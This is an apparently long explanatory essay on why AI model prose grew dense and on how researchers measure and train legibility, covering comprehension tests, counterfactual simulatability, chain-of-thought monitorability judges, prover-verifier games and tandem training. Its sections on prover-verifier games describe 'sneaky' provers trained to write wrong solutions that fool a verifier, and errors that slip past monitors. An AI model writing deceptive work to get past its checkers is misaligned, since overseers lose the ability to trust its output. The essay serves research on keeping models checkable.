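Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, reportedly offered a different explanation on September 23, 2026, when asked why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write well. The account comes from *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

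The later models reportedly had more training on mathematics and code, and a large amount on writing technical explanations for other AI models. Language models can hold far more text in working memory than people can and pick up subtler cues. A model rewarded for explaining things to other models will therefore settle on a style that suits them but is too dense for people. Kernion attributed the problem to the rewards, some of which favour explanations that a model understands and others explanations that a person understands. The more training a model gets on mathematics and code, the more its developers need to reward concise explanations that people can follow.

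Kernion said that Anthropic had found a better balance with Opus 5.5 and was happier with its writing than with any other model's since Opus 4.6. Kernion did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6. Clark and colleagues measured an improvement between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which is consistent with Kernion's account. But the report gives no figures, and Anthropic presumably changed many other things between the two models.

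If Kernion is right, the training rewarded models for being understood by other models rather than by people. An explanation that teaches another model something may depend on a term defined 3,000 words earlier, which the model can look back at but a person has forgotten.

### Which pressure matters most

Clark and colleagues favour compression as the explanation. They argue that models learn to fit more meaning into fewer words because developers reward correct answers while limited context windows discourage long text. They link this to verifiable rewards rather than human ratings, because ratings tend to favour longer answers. The frontier models tend to leave out "that", and their small model learned to do the same under a length penalty.

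Other details fit less well with the idea that pressure to save tokens made the prose dense. Opus 5 was the only model to reach the limit on total text in the coding sessions, which it did in three out of five. Strong pressure to save tokens ought to have led it to write fewer sentences as well as denser ones. Opus 5.5 writes more clearly than Opus 5, yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts its running costs 40% lower, and Oberoi attributes part of the saving to using fewer tokens. Those tokens include reasoning and code, so they are only a rough guide to the length of the prose. Some of the features that make the prose hard to read also make it longer, as when "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" replaces "we're going in circles".

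Training for machine readers would explain text that is both dense and long, since neither is much of a problem for a reader with an excellent memory. But this explanation comes from a press report about one company, and models from OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot share many of the same features. Those companies may train their models in similar ways, and some models may also have copied the style. In a personal blog post, *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) observes that models trained partly on Claude's output, such as the newer Kimi K3, also sound like Claude.

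A third possibility is that the style of a model's private reasoning carries over into its answers. RLVR rewards only the result, so reasoning text can become terse and idiosyncratic, as R1-Zero's did. If the model keeps these habits when it addresses a user, its answer will read like notes to itself. The best evidence is Olmo Think, which was the only one of the five small models that reasoned before answering and the only one whose answers resembled those of the frontier models. But one model is weak evidence, and the limited spread of habits in the Qwen experiment suggests that the effect may be weaker than it seems.

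Human ratings may also have contributed. The blogger cmart doubts that millions of small choices by raters produced Claude's style, because authors have competed for readers for centuries without converging on anything similar. That argument is not very strong, because comparing two short answers is different from choosing a book, and preference training can turn raters' slight preference for vivid verbs into a constant habit.

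These causes can all operate at once, and the evidence so far doesn't separate them. The most informative study would follow one model through training and count the same features in its reasoning and its answers at each stage. If the style leaks from private reasoning, the features should appear there first. If a length penalty is responsible, the features should become more common when the developer introduces it. Clark and colleagues point out that outsiders can't do this at scale, although the companies that train the models could.

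What developers should change depends on which cause matters most. They could exempt the final answer from a length penalty, use people instead of models to judge explanations, or train the answer separately from the reasoning. Kernion's remedy of rewarding explanations that people find easy to follow could help in any of these cases. But if developers measure ease by asking readers how clear an answer felt, they will again be rewarding a feeling of clarity. Students had the same feeling in the smoother physics lectures, where they learned less.

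## How to measure whether a reader understood

A developer who wants to know what readers learned, and not only how clear an answer felt, has to give them a task, such as answering questions, explaining the subject in their own words, predicting how a model will behave or looking for mistakes. An answer can prepare readers well for one of these tasks and badly for another.

### Comprehension questions

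Researchers most often use a quiz to measure how much reading an answer improves comprehension. The comparison is fairest when they randomly assign participants to read the answer or receive no text. Testing the same people before and after reading takes fewer participants, but they learn from the first test what to look for.

The questions should cover what the answer states, what follows from it and what it leaves open. For the longer reply about warfarin and ibuprofen, a question on a stated fact could be "What may black stools be a sign of?" An inference question could be "Would a new painkiller that also hampers platelets be safe with warfarin?" A question the reply leaves open could be "Is paracetamol safe with warfarin?" The reply never mentions paracetamol, so the correct answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A careless reader might extend the warning to every painkiller or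 assume that any drug the reply doesn't name is fine.

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of a program that predicts the risk of a disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each, one that the explanation settled and one that it left open, as true, false or impossible to infer. For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how much the program relied on measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The chart shows whether the program relies most on glucose, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk, because it gives the size of each influence and not its direction.

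On the settled statements, people got 85% right with a plot of how the prediction changed with two measurements, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a sentence describing a change that would have lowered the predicted risk, and 50% with the program's full equation or decision tree. The open statements were much harder. People did best on these with the sentence, but even then only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four.

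People also found the plot and the bar chart easiest to understand. A quiz limited to stated facts would have confirmed that impression and missed the false conclusions people drew. Those who misread the bar chart or the full model were more confident than those who recognised its limits, which is a good reason to ask readers how confident they are in each answer. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy also mislead them more, but the evidence is mixed, since on the open statements only the sentence differed clearly from the full model.

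Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. Suppose that a share c of readers know the answer to a question with four options, and the rest pick at random. The share who get it right is p = c + (1 − c)/4, which rearranges to

corrected score = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 40% becomes 20%, and 70% becomes 60%. In the warfarin example, the gain from the longer reply grows from 30 points to 40, and the gain from the shorter one grows from 5 points to about 7. Because the correction multiplies every gain by the same factor, it can't change which reply produces the larger gain. The correction matters when researchers compare quizzes with different numbers of options.

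The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options. Xuan and colleagues' participants probably did not, since they avoided the option "cannot infer". A group that answers without reading the text is a better safeguard than the formula because it shows how people actually guess.

A quiz straight after reading can't show what people will remember. To measure that, researchers can test some readers immediately and others a week later. Testing the same people twice would distort the second score, because taking a test helps people remember the material. An immediate test is enough for instructions on resetting a router, but a patient may need to recall the signs of bleeding months later.

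A quiz measures only what its author thought to ask. An author who has already read one of the answers being compared may write questions that favour it, so it is safer to write the questions from the subject matter before reading any of the answers. Quizzes also need many readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of readers who get a single question right, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group, though asking each person several questions reduces that number.

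### Teach-back

Clinicians often check understanding with teach-back, which means asking patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard, such as how they will take a medicine at home. If a patient gets something wrong, the clinician explains it another way and asks again. Clinicians therefore use teach-back as much to teach patients as to test their understanding.

To measure understanding this way, researchers can list the points a good explanation should contain before anyone reads the answers. Two graders who don't know which answer a reader saw then mark each point as present, missing or wrong. For the longer reply about warfarin, the list might have five points: don't combine the two drugs, ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining, it interferes with platelets, naproxen carries the same risk, and black stools need urgent care. A reader who says "I shouldn't take ibuprofen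 because it's bad with my warfarin" has given one of the five points. Only the first attempt should count, because if a clinician keeps explaining until the patient gets it right, every patient will end with a perfect score.

Teach-back can reveal misconceptions that no question writer anticipated, and it is hard to pass by guessing. But a reader with a good memory can repeat the answer's phrases without understanding them, so graders should follow up by asking the reader to apply the answer to a new case. Readers may also leave out a point because it seems obvious, so an omission is weaker evidence of ignorance than a mistake. Explaining something helps people learn it, so researchers who also want quiz scores should get them from a separate group.

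### Predicting a model's answers

Sometimes a person needs to understand the model itself. Hospital staff who use a model to sort patients, for example, need to anticipate how it will sort the next one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test of this understanding, called counterfactual simulatability. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A reader then uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions, or counterfactuals.

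Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. Another language model writes related questions about sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats. The explanation implies a "yes" for the first three. It implies nothing about bats, which aren't birds, so the test drops that question. The test then has two scores:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

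generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If the model answers "yes" for sparrows but "no" for penguins and ostriches, the reader has correctly predicted one answer in three, so precision is 33%. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, where a similarity of 1 means identical. If the three pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.6 and generality is 0.4. An explanation based on wings and body weight would also cover bats and aeroplanes, so its generality would be higher.

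The model in this example is right about penguins, but its explanation fails because it gives the reader the wrong idea of how the model will answer. Conversely, a false explanation gets a perfect precision score if the model makes the same mistake every time. The test therefore measures how well a reader understands the model, not whether they have learned anything true about birds.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. To check the method, the team had a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

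Chen and colleagues also asked people to judge how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual correctness and logic. Plausibility had almost no relation to precision (correlations of 0.01 and 0.02 by two standard methods). Different raters' plausibility judgements correlated much more strongly with each other (0.39 and 0.38), so disagreement between raters can't fully explain the result. Precision was also a noisy measure because each explanation had only about five or six usable questions, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher. They conclude that training models on human approval may not make the models' explanations more precise.

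Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer outputs, whose exact wording no reader could predict. They split each explanation into small claims, such as "a news summary will include the key event", and measured precision, the share of claims that held for a new input. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 81% to 89% for news summaries but 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

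Part of that gap may come from the method, because the language model that split up the explanations did so correctly 96% of the time for news and 57% of the time for medicine. A control group would also help here, because most people can guess that a news summary will include the main event, so they may predict correctly without the explanation.

### Looking for mistakes

A checkability test gives readers a mix of right and wrong answers and asks which ones they accept. It needs separate scores for the share of right answers that readers accept (correct acceptances) and the share of wrong answers that they accept (false acceptances). These scores measure completeness and soundness, the two abilities that Kirchner and colleagues require of a checker.

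Readers' overall accuracy in judging answers depends on how often the answers are right, as it does with explanations that only make people more trusting. Suppose that readers accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the answers are written in style A, and 70% and 30% in style B. If half of the answers are right, readers judge 65% of them correctly in style A and 70% in style B. If 90% of the answers are right, readers judge 85% correctly in style A and still 70% in style B. Style A then ranks higher, even though readers accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

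Subtracting false acceptances from correct ones gives 30 points for A and 40 for B, whatever the mix of answers. Even this can mislead, because some styles simply make people readier to accept. Psychologists separate readiness from ability with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(correct acceptances) − z(false acceptances)

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The result is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 for A and 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 for B. By this measure, readers are about equally good at telling right from wrong in both styles, and style A mainly makes them more willing to say yes.

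Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were right, allowing 45 seconds for each. Half the solutions were right and half were wrong. They barred calculators and scratch paper, and randomly mixed solutions from different stages of a model's training. In an earlier pilot, they had shown the stages in order over a month, and they suspect that practice or fatigue distorted the results. Their main human results give overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether a reader accepted too many wrong solutions or rejected too many right ones.

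A time limit makes the test realistic for readers in a hurry, but it also favours answers short enough to read in time. If the wrong answers contain only crude mistakes, any style will look easy to check. People can also catch a mistake without understanding the subject.

### Letting a weaker model finish the reasoning

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) replaces the human reader with a small language model. Its measure, transfer utility, is based on the assumption that each additional step of clear reasoning should help a weaker reader get closer to the answer.

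A strong model solves a problem, and the researchers keep its written reasoning. They give a weak model the first three sentences and let it finish the problem. They then repeat this with longer and longer openings, adding three sentences at a time, until the weak model has the whole text. For a strong model T, let μ_T(x) be the share of problems that the weak models solve after reading the first x% of its reasoning. First-order transfer utility (FOTU) is the average of these shares:

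FOTU(T) = (1/|X|) × Σ μ_T(x), summed over every x in X

X is the set of points at 2%, 4% and so on up to 100%, and |X| is the number of points.

In an invented case with five points, the weak model solves 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally 95% of the problems with one strong model's reasoning, an average of 59%. With another strong model's reasoning, it solves 15%, 15%, 20%, 20% and finally 95%, an average of 33%. Both texts eventually lead to the answer, but the second leaves out steps the weak model needed along the way.

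A text that gave away the answer in its first sentence would do well on both measures. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only openings that end before the answer first appears, and the rankings changed little (average correlation 0.84). They also added a second-order measure, which is higher when the points where the weak model first succeeds are spread evenly over the text.

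Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems. The weak models had 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but ranked 11th on first-order transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second on that measure with an accuracy of 58%. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and adjusting for length barely changed it.

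Their summary that the best-performing models rank lowest on transfer utility is too strong. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and came first and third on transfer utility. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility, calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks, is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. Transfer utility correlated more strongly with length (0.68), perhaps because it takes space to spell out the steps a weak model needs.

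On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, reward-model scores had almost no correlation with first-order transfer utility (−0.09 to 0.02). Preference training on those scores would therefore do little to make a model write reasoning that a weaker reader could use.

Transfer utility predicted how well a weak model could catch wrong solutions in mathematics. When the researchers planted errors, it had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of the weak model's warnings that were justified. In graduate science, the relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning.

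The weak model was also better at checking GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics when the errors were planted (0.83) than when they had arisen naturally (0.47), on a combined measure of errors caught and false alarms avoided, where 1 is perfect. Tests that rely on planted errors may therefore make a model's reasoning look easier to check than it is.

Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and they note that legibility for people could differ. A small model may fail at a step that any adult finds obvious, for example. A developer who rewarded transfer utility might also recreate the problem that Kernion reportedly described at Anthropic, where models learned to write for other models.

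### Formulas, word counts and AI judges

The cheapest measures need no reader at all. The Flesch Reading Ease formula, for example, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

with higher scores for easier text. "Take two pills, not four" and "Take four pills, not two" both score 117, because each consists of five one-syllable words. The formula can flag a 60-word sentence, but it ignores word order, missing steps and truth. Counts of the grammatical features that Clark and colleagues studied come closer to what slows readers down, but they can't detect a missing step either.

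A language model can take meaning into account when it scores a text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives instructions for an AI judge that scores a model's reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning in the language they used, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the answer.

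Some examples in the instructions use a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. Reasoning that only says to compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. A complete explanation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English.

The team tested the judge by damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense cut legibility scores to half the maximum or less, and deleting paragraphs or important steps lowered coverage scores. On undamaged reasoning about hard problems, five models scored from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage.

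These checks show that the judge can detect severe damage, but not that it can distinguish an excellent explanation from an adequate one. GPT-OSS-120B, which came 11th of 12 on transfer utility, scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The two studies used mostly different problems, so the results don't contradict each other, but scores this close to the maximum make it hard to rank models.

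Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability determines which steps it treats as necessary, so a strong judge may overlook a gap that would stop a beginner. Their instructions to the judge don't penalise wordiness or wrong turns, which makes sense because their purpose is to let people monitor a model for signs of bad intentions, but someone who wants to learn from the text would care about both. They advise against training on the scores, because a measure tends to become less reliable once a model is optimised for it.

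Even an accurate judge can lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 100 difficult science questions, and much of it appeared unintelligible. The blogger nostalgebraist later reran the experiment in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, with the same code and judge but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The model also answered slightly more questions correctly.

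The judge had been right about the gibberish, but it most likely came from a faulty setup at the first host, not from the model's training. Jose conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and mentioned separate feedback that the judge had exaggerated how illegible some reasoning was when it was only hard to follow.

### Cost and blind spots

| Instrument | What it measures | Cost | Main blind spot |
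|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | What readers can state or infer after reading | High: often hundreds of readers, and new questions for each subject | Anything the author didn't think to ask |
| Teach-back | What readers can explain unprompted | High: readers and trained graders | Skill with words, and points that readers leave out as obvious |
| Counterfactual simulatability | How well readers can predict the model | Medium to high: several judgements per explanation, though a model can make some of them | Whether the explanation is true |
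| Checkability test | How well readers tell right answers from wrong ones | High: readers, and answers known to be right or wrong | Readers who catch a mistake without understanding the subject |
| Transfer utility | How far partial reasoning helps a weaker model | Medium: many model runs, no people | Differences between small models and people |
| Readability formula | Length of words and sentences | Almost nothing | Meaning |
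| Counts of difficult features | Grammar and wording that tend to slow readers | Low: software and a comparison text | Missing steps and undefined terms |
| AI judge of legibility | Whether a model finds the text clear and complete | Low: one model call per text | Gaps that the judge fills from its own knowledge |

Only the cheaper measures are practical for scoring every answer during training. A developer can test one of them by using it to score a few hundred answers, quizzing people on the same answers, and checking whether the two sets of scores correlate. In Guo and colleagues' study of medical summaries, the only automated measure that passed this test worked by answering questions about the text. This suggests that a simulated reader that takes a quiz may predict people's understanding better than a judge that rates clarity.

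## Training a strong model to be followed by a weaker one

Developers can't test whether people understand every answer a model writes during training, but they can have a smaller language model read them all. Several training methods therefore reward a strong model for solutions that a weaker model can check or continue. These methods assume that people can follow what the weaker model can follow.

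Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI give several reasons for training a strong model to write text that a weaker model can check. Language models already help people judge other models' output, and they are easier to scale up than human judges. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the checker is and see how the strong model's writing changes. If future models become too advanced for people to give much useful feedback, text that a weaker model can verify may still be easier for people to assess.

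### A prover, a verifier and an adversary

The method with the most evidence from people is the prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover is either helpful, and rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, and rewarded for incorrect ones that do.

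The sneaky prover is trained to find mistakes that the verifier overlooks, so that the next verifier can learn to catch them. A prover trained only to convince the verifier would otherwise drift towards those mistakes, just as a model in preference training drifts towards whatever its reward model overrates.

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems with known answers, including 100,000 that they generated with ChatGPT. They divided the problems between the prover and the verifier so that the two never trained on the same problem. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

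The verifier trains first in each round. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model. But a program decides which solution is better by comparing each solution's final answer with the known one, so raters' tastes don't affect the score. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and half are right and half are wrong.

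The prover then trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models start every round from their original state, and the rounds differ only in the mix of solutions used to train the verifier.

For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution that does not score above average earns −1, whether it is right or wrong. If a solution scores above average, the helpful prover gains the difference for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one. In this invented batch, the average score is 1:

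| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward for the helpful prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| B, wrong | 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| C, right | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| D, wrong | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

For the sneaky prover, the signs for A and B are reversed, so it would lose 2 points for A and gain 1 for B. Solution C is correct, but the helpful prover loses as many points for it as for a wrong solution, because C convinced the verifier less than the average solution did.

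The team also tried a reward that put correctness first. A right solution from the helpful prover earned the verifier's score, and a wrong one earned a fixed penalty. This worked less well, probably because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could score solutions by style without learning to spot errors. A very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout training with this reward, but it was close to guessing by the last round with the reward in the table.

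Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game leads to a reliable verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the sneaky prover can gain by switching to that solution, so the game is not stable. It is stable only when the helpful prover is always right and the verifier accepts its solutions and rejects every wrong solution. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution and always choose their best one, which real models can't do, so training only approximates this result.

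### How hard the verifier became to fool

In later rounds, the sneaky prover tended to need more training steps before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This might have happened because both roles shared one model, so the team trained separate models only to fool the verifier.

These attackers also generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. Wrong solutions that got past the verifier in early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a small slip in otherwise sound working.

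The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but failed when it had a ten-thousandth or an equal amount. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. With equal compute, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the prover's work at all, and that a prover can too easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Poorly chosen training settings may also have contributed.

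### The legibility tax

For comparison, the team trained the same prover for correct answers alone. It became more accurate than the helpful prover, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer. Late in training, its text was largely unintelligible even though it still reached the right answer. The difference in accuracy is the legibility tax:

legibility tax = accuracy when trained only to be correct − accuracy when also trained to be easy to check

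*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the prover's accuracy as 80% when trained for correctness alone and 60% when trained with the prover-verifier method, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the method kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the prover started at about 40%.

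The accuracy lost by training for legibility depends on when training stops. The model trained only for correctness would have been less accurate but easier to follow if the team had stopped its training earlier. A fairer comparison would use two models that are equally easy to check.

Three features of the experiment may also have increased the tax. The prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. The helpful and sneaky roles shared one set of parameters, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest is one reason the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The reward penalised right answers that were less convincing than average.

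### A test with people in a hurry

In the 45-second test described earlier, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements of solutions from the starting model, the correctness-only model at two stages, and the helpful prover after each round.

OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging the solutions most heavily optimised for correctness as when judging less optimised ones. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

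Training against a small verifier therefore preserved legibility while accuracy rose, but did not make solutions easier to check than they were at the start. The starting model had already learned from mathematics written by people. One of OpenAI's examples is a problem about the age of a girl's father. The starting model's solution is two calculations. After five rounds of training, the model restates each fact before using it and works out each person's age in turn.

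The wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive. The evidence on deceptive solutions comes from the flawed pilot mentioned earlier, which had only ten judges. The judges became worse at assessing the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that errors a small verifier misses are also harder for people to spot, but this conclusion has much weaker support than the finding about helpful solutions.

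The main study also left out about a third of the problems in each round because a model had solved them either every time or never in 128 attempts. Correctness-only training harmed people's judgement most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, so the study may overstate how much this training harms legibility on problems that a model solves easily.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

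Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid the tax by using one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a clear justification. Kim and Lee built such a system, the decoupled prover-verifier game. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier could check it. The solver and translator were both 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

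The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, even when that answer is wrong. It receives a reward of −2 if it changes the answer or if its rewrite scores no better than average with the verifier. Otherwise, it gains the adjusted verifier score when the solver was right and loses that amount when the solver was wrong. This rewards the translator for making right answers convincing and discourages it from making wrong ones convincing. As in the original game, an adversary learns to write convincing cases for wrong answers, and the verifier then trains on them.

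Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator (decoupled game) | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax is 34.7 points for the ordinary game and 0.1 points, or one problem in 1,024, for the decoupled one. The second figure is low largely because the design only required the translator to copy an answer it was given, which it did 99.8% of the time.

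It is less clear whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no experiments with people. They observe that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured over two rounds of training, and that the adversary took longer to fool the verifier in the second round.

Kim and Lee acknowledge that the tax may also have arisen because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before it began to write the proof. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so developers could apply a checkability reward to the answer alone and leave the reasoning unconstrained.

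The translator can justify the answer in a way unrelated to how the solver found it, because the reward compares only the final answers. This is a problem for readers who need to predict the model's next decision, like the hospital staff in the earlier example, but not for a reader who wants to check a mathematical result, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver reached the answer.

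### Handing over in the middle of a solution

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a weaker model can take over part of the work. A senior model, which is being trained, and a frozen junior model write each solution together. A fair coin toss at the start of each new word decides which model writes it. If the solution reaches the right answer, training makes the senior more likely to write that text. The basic version discards failed solutions. After training, the senior works alone.

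With so many handoffs, the senior model may not get to finish a step it starts. If it writes the first word of a ten-word step, the chance that it also writes the other nine is 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500. It therefore risks losing the reward if it takes a shortcut that the junior model can't continue.

The senior was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics, and it solved 39% of the test problems. The junior was the general chat version of the same model, which solved 24%. The senior had learned from its fine-tuning data to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, as in «14/2=7», a notation the junior did not use.

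Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the brackets, but within 20 updates none did. The senior's accuracy was then 33% and later settled at around 30%, still above the junior's. When West and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning without a junior, the brackets stayed in 99% of answers, so the handoffs must have caused the change. Accuracy also fell in that run, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the simple learning method caused much of the loss. A refined version of the method, which also learned from failed solutions and gave the junior's words less weight, removed the brackets and kept accuracy at about 40%.

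This doesn't prove that the senior dropped the notation because it confused the junior. In the main runs, training reinforced every word of a successful solution, including the junior's, so the senior was partly learning to imitate a model that didn't use the brackets. The refined version reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it, because the junior's words still counted a fifth as much as the senior's.

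The jargon was also simple. Few people would struggle with «14/2=7», and removing it is much easier than making a difficult argument clear. West and colleagues chose the notation because a program could easily count it.

In other runs, the senior received its problems in English while the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior switched to the junior's language within 50 updates for German, French and Serbian, and within 80 for Bulgarian. No one had told it which language to use, so the method can correct a mismatch that the developer has not identified. But because the senior adapted to the junior rather than to the person asking, someone who wrote to the trained model in English could get a reply in Serbian.

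### Handoffs with a newer model

The follow-up, *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), applies tandem training to competition mathematics. The senior and junior began as identical copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and only the senior was trained. Unlike in the earlier experiment, training reinforced only the senior's own words, so the senior was not directly trained to imitate the junior.

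Jiao and colleagues kept the word-by-word handoffs because the senior could exploit longer turns. If control changed only at the end of a sentence, for example, the senior could keep writing by never ending the sentence. For testing, they let the two models take turns at whole steps of reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

| | Ordinary RLVR | Tandem training |
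|---|---|---|
| Senior alone | 55.56% | 54.85% |
| Senior and junior taking turns | 52.40% | 54.74% |
| Share of the senior's solo score kept | 94.3% | 99.8% |

Tandem training did not clearly reduce accuracy. When the models took turns, it improved the score by only 2.3 points, which is about the standard error on each score.

The senior might have done well with the junior because it had changed less from their shared starting model. To test this, the team trained a model with ordinary RLVR and a strong penalty for moving away from the junior. It kept 98.0% of its solo score when taking turns, but that solo score was only 50.15%, so the handoffs achieved something the penalty did not.

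The senior's writing changed too. After ordinary RLVR, it overused headings, bold labels and dividing lines, whereas tandem training led it to use more phrases that connect one step to the next. These might help a human reader see why a step follows, but the team did not test this.

Jiao and colleagues point out that a successful joint solution does not show that the junior understood the senior. The junior may have solved its part independently, or the senior may have corrected the junior's errors.

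*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a single handoff from a larger model to a smaller one. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, writes a full solution, and the training program cuts it off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. A frozen model with 3 billion parameters then tries to finish it. The larger model earns 1 point if the smaller one reaches the right answer and 0.1 if its own full solution was right, plus a reward for correct formatting.

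After training, the larger model solved 77.0% of problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 76.2% after ordinary RLVR. It also did better on three other mathematics tests. Rewarding a model for helping a weaker one therefore doesn't always carry a legibility tax. But the smaller model may sometimes succeed because the answer appears before the cut, so the reward doesn't guarantee a clear explanation.

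### Checking, rewriting and continuing

| Method | What the reward favours | Accuracy given up | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Right answers that a small model finds convincing | About 20 points | Judging solutions in 45 seconds |
| Decoupled game | Rewrites that keep the solver's answer and make right answers convincing | 0.1 points | None |
| Tandem training, Llama 2 | Text that leads to the right answer when a junior writes half the words | About 9 points, or almost none in the refined version | None |
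| Tandem training, Qwen3 | The same | 0.7 points, within the margin of error | None |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the models and problems differ. The rewards also lead to different kinds of writing. Suppose a student asks for a proof that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2. West and colleagues note that a strong model might begin with a generating function, an advanced technique that represents a whole sequence as a single formula. A verifier could accept this proof if every step were clear enough to check. But a junior that didn't know the technique would probably fail to continue the proof, so tandem training would favour a more familiar method such as induction.

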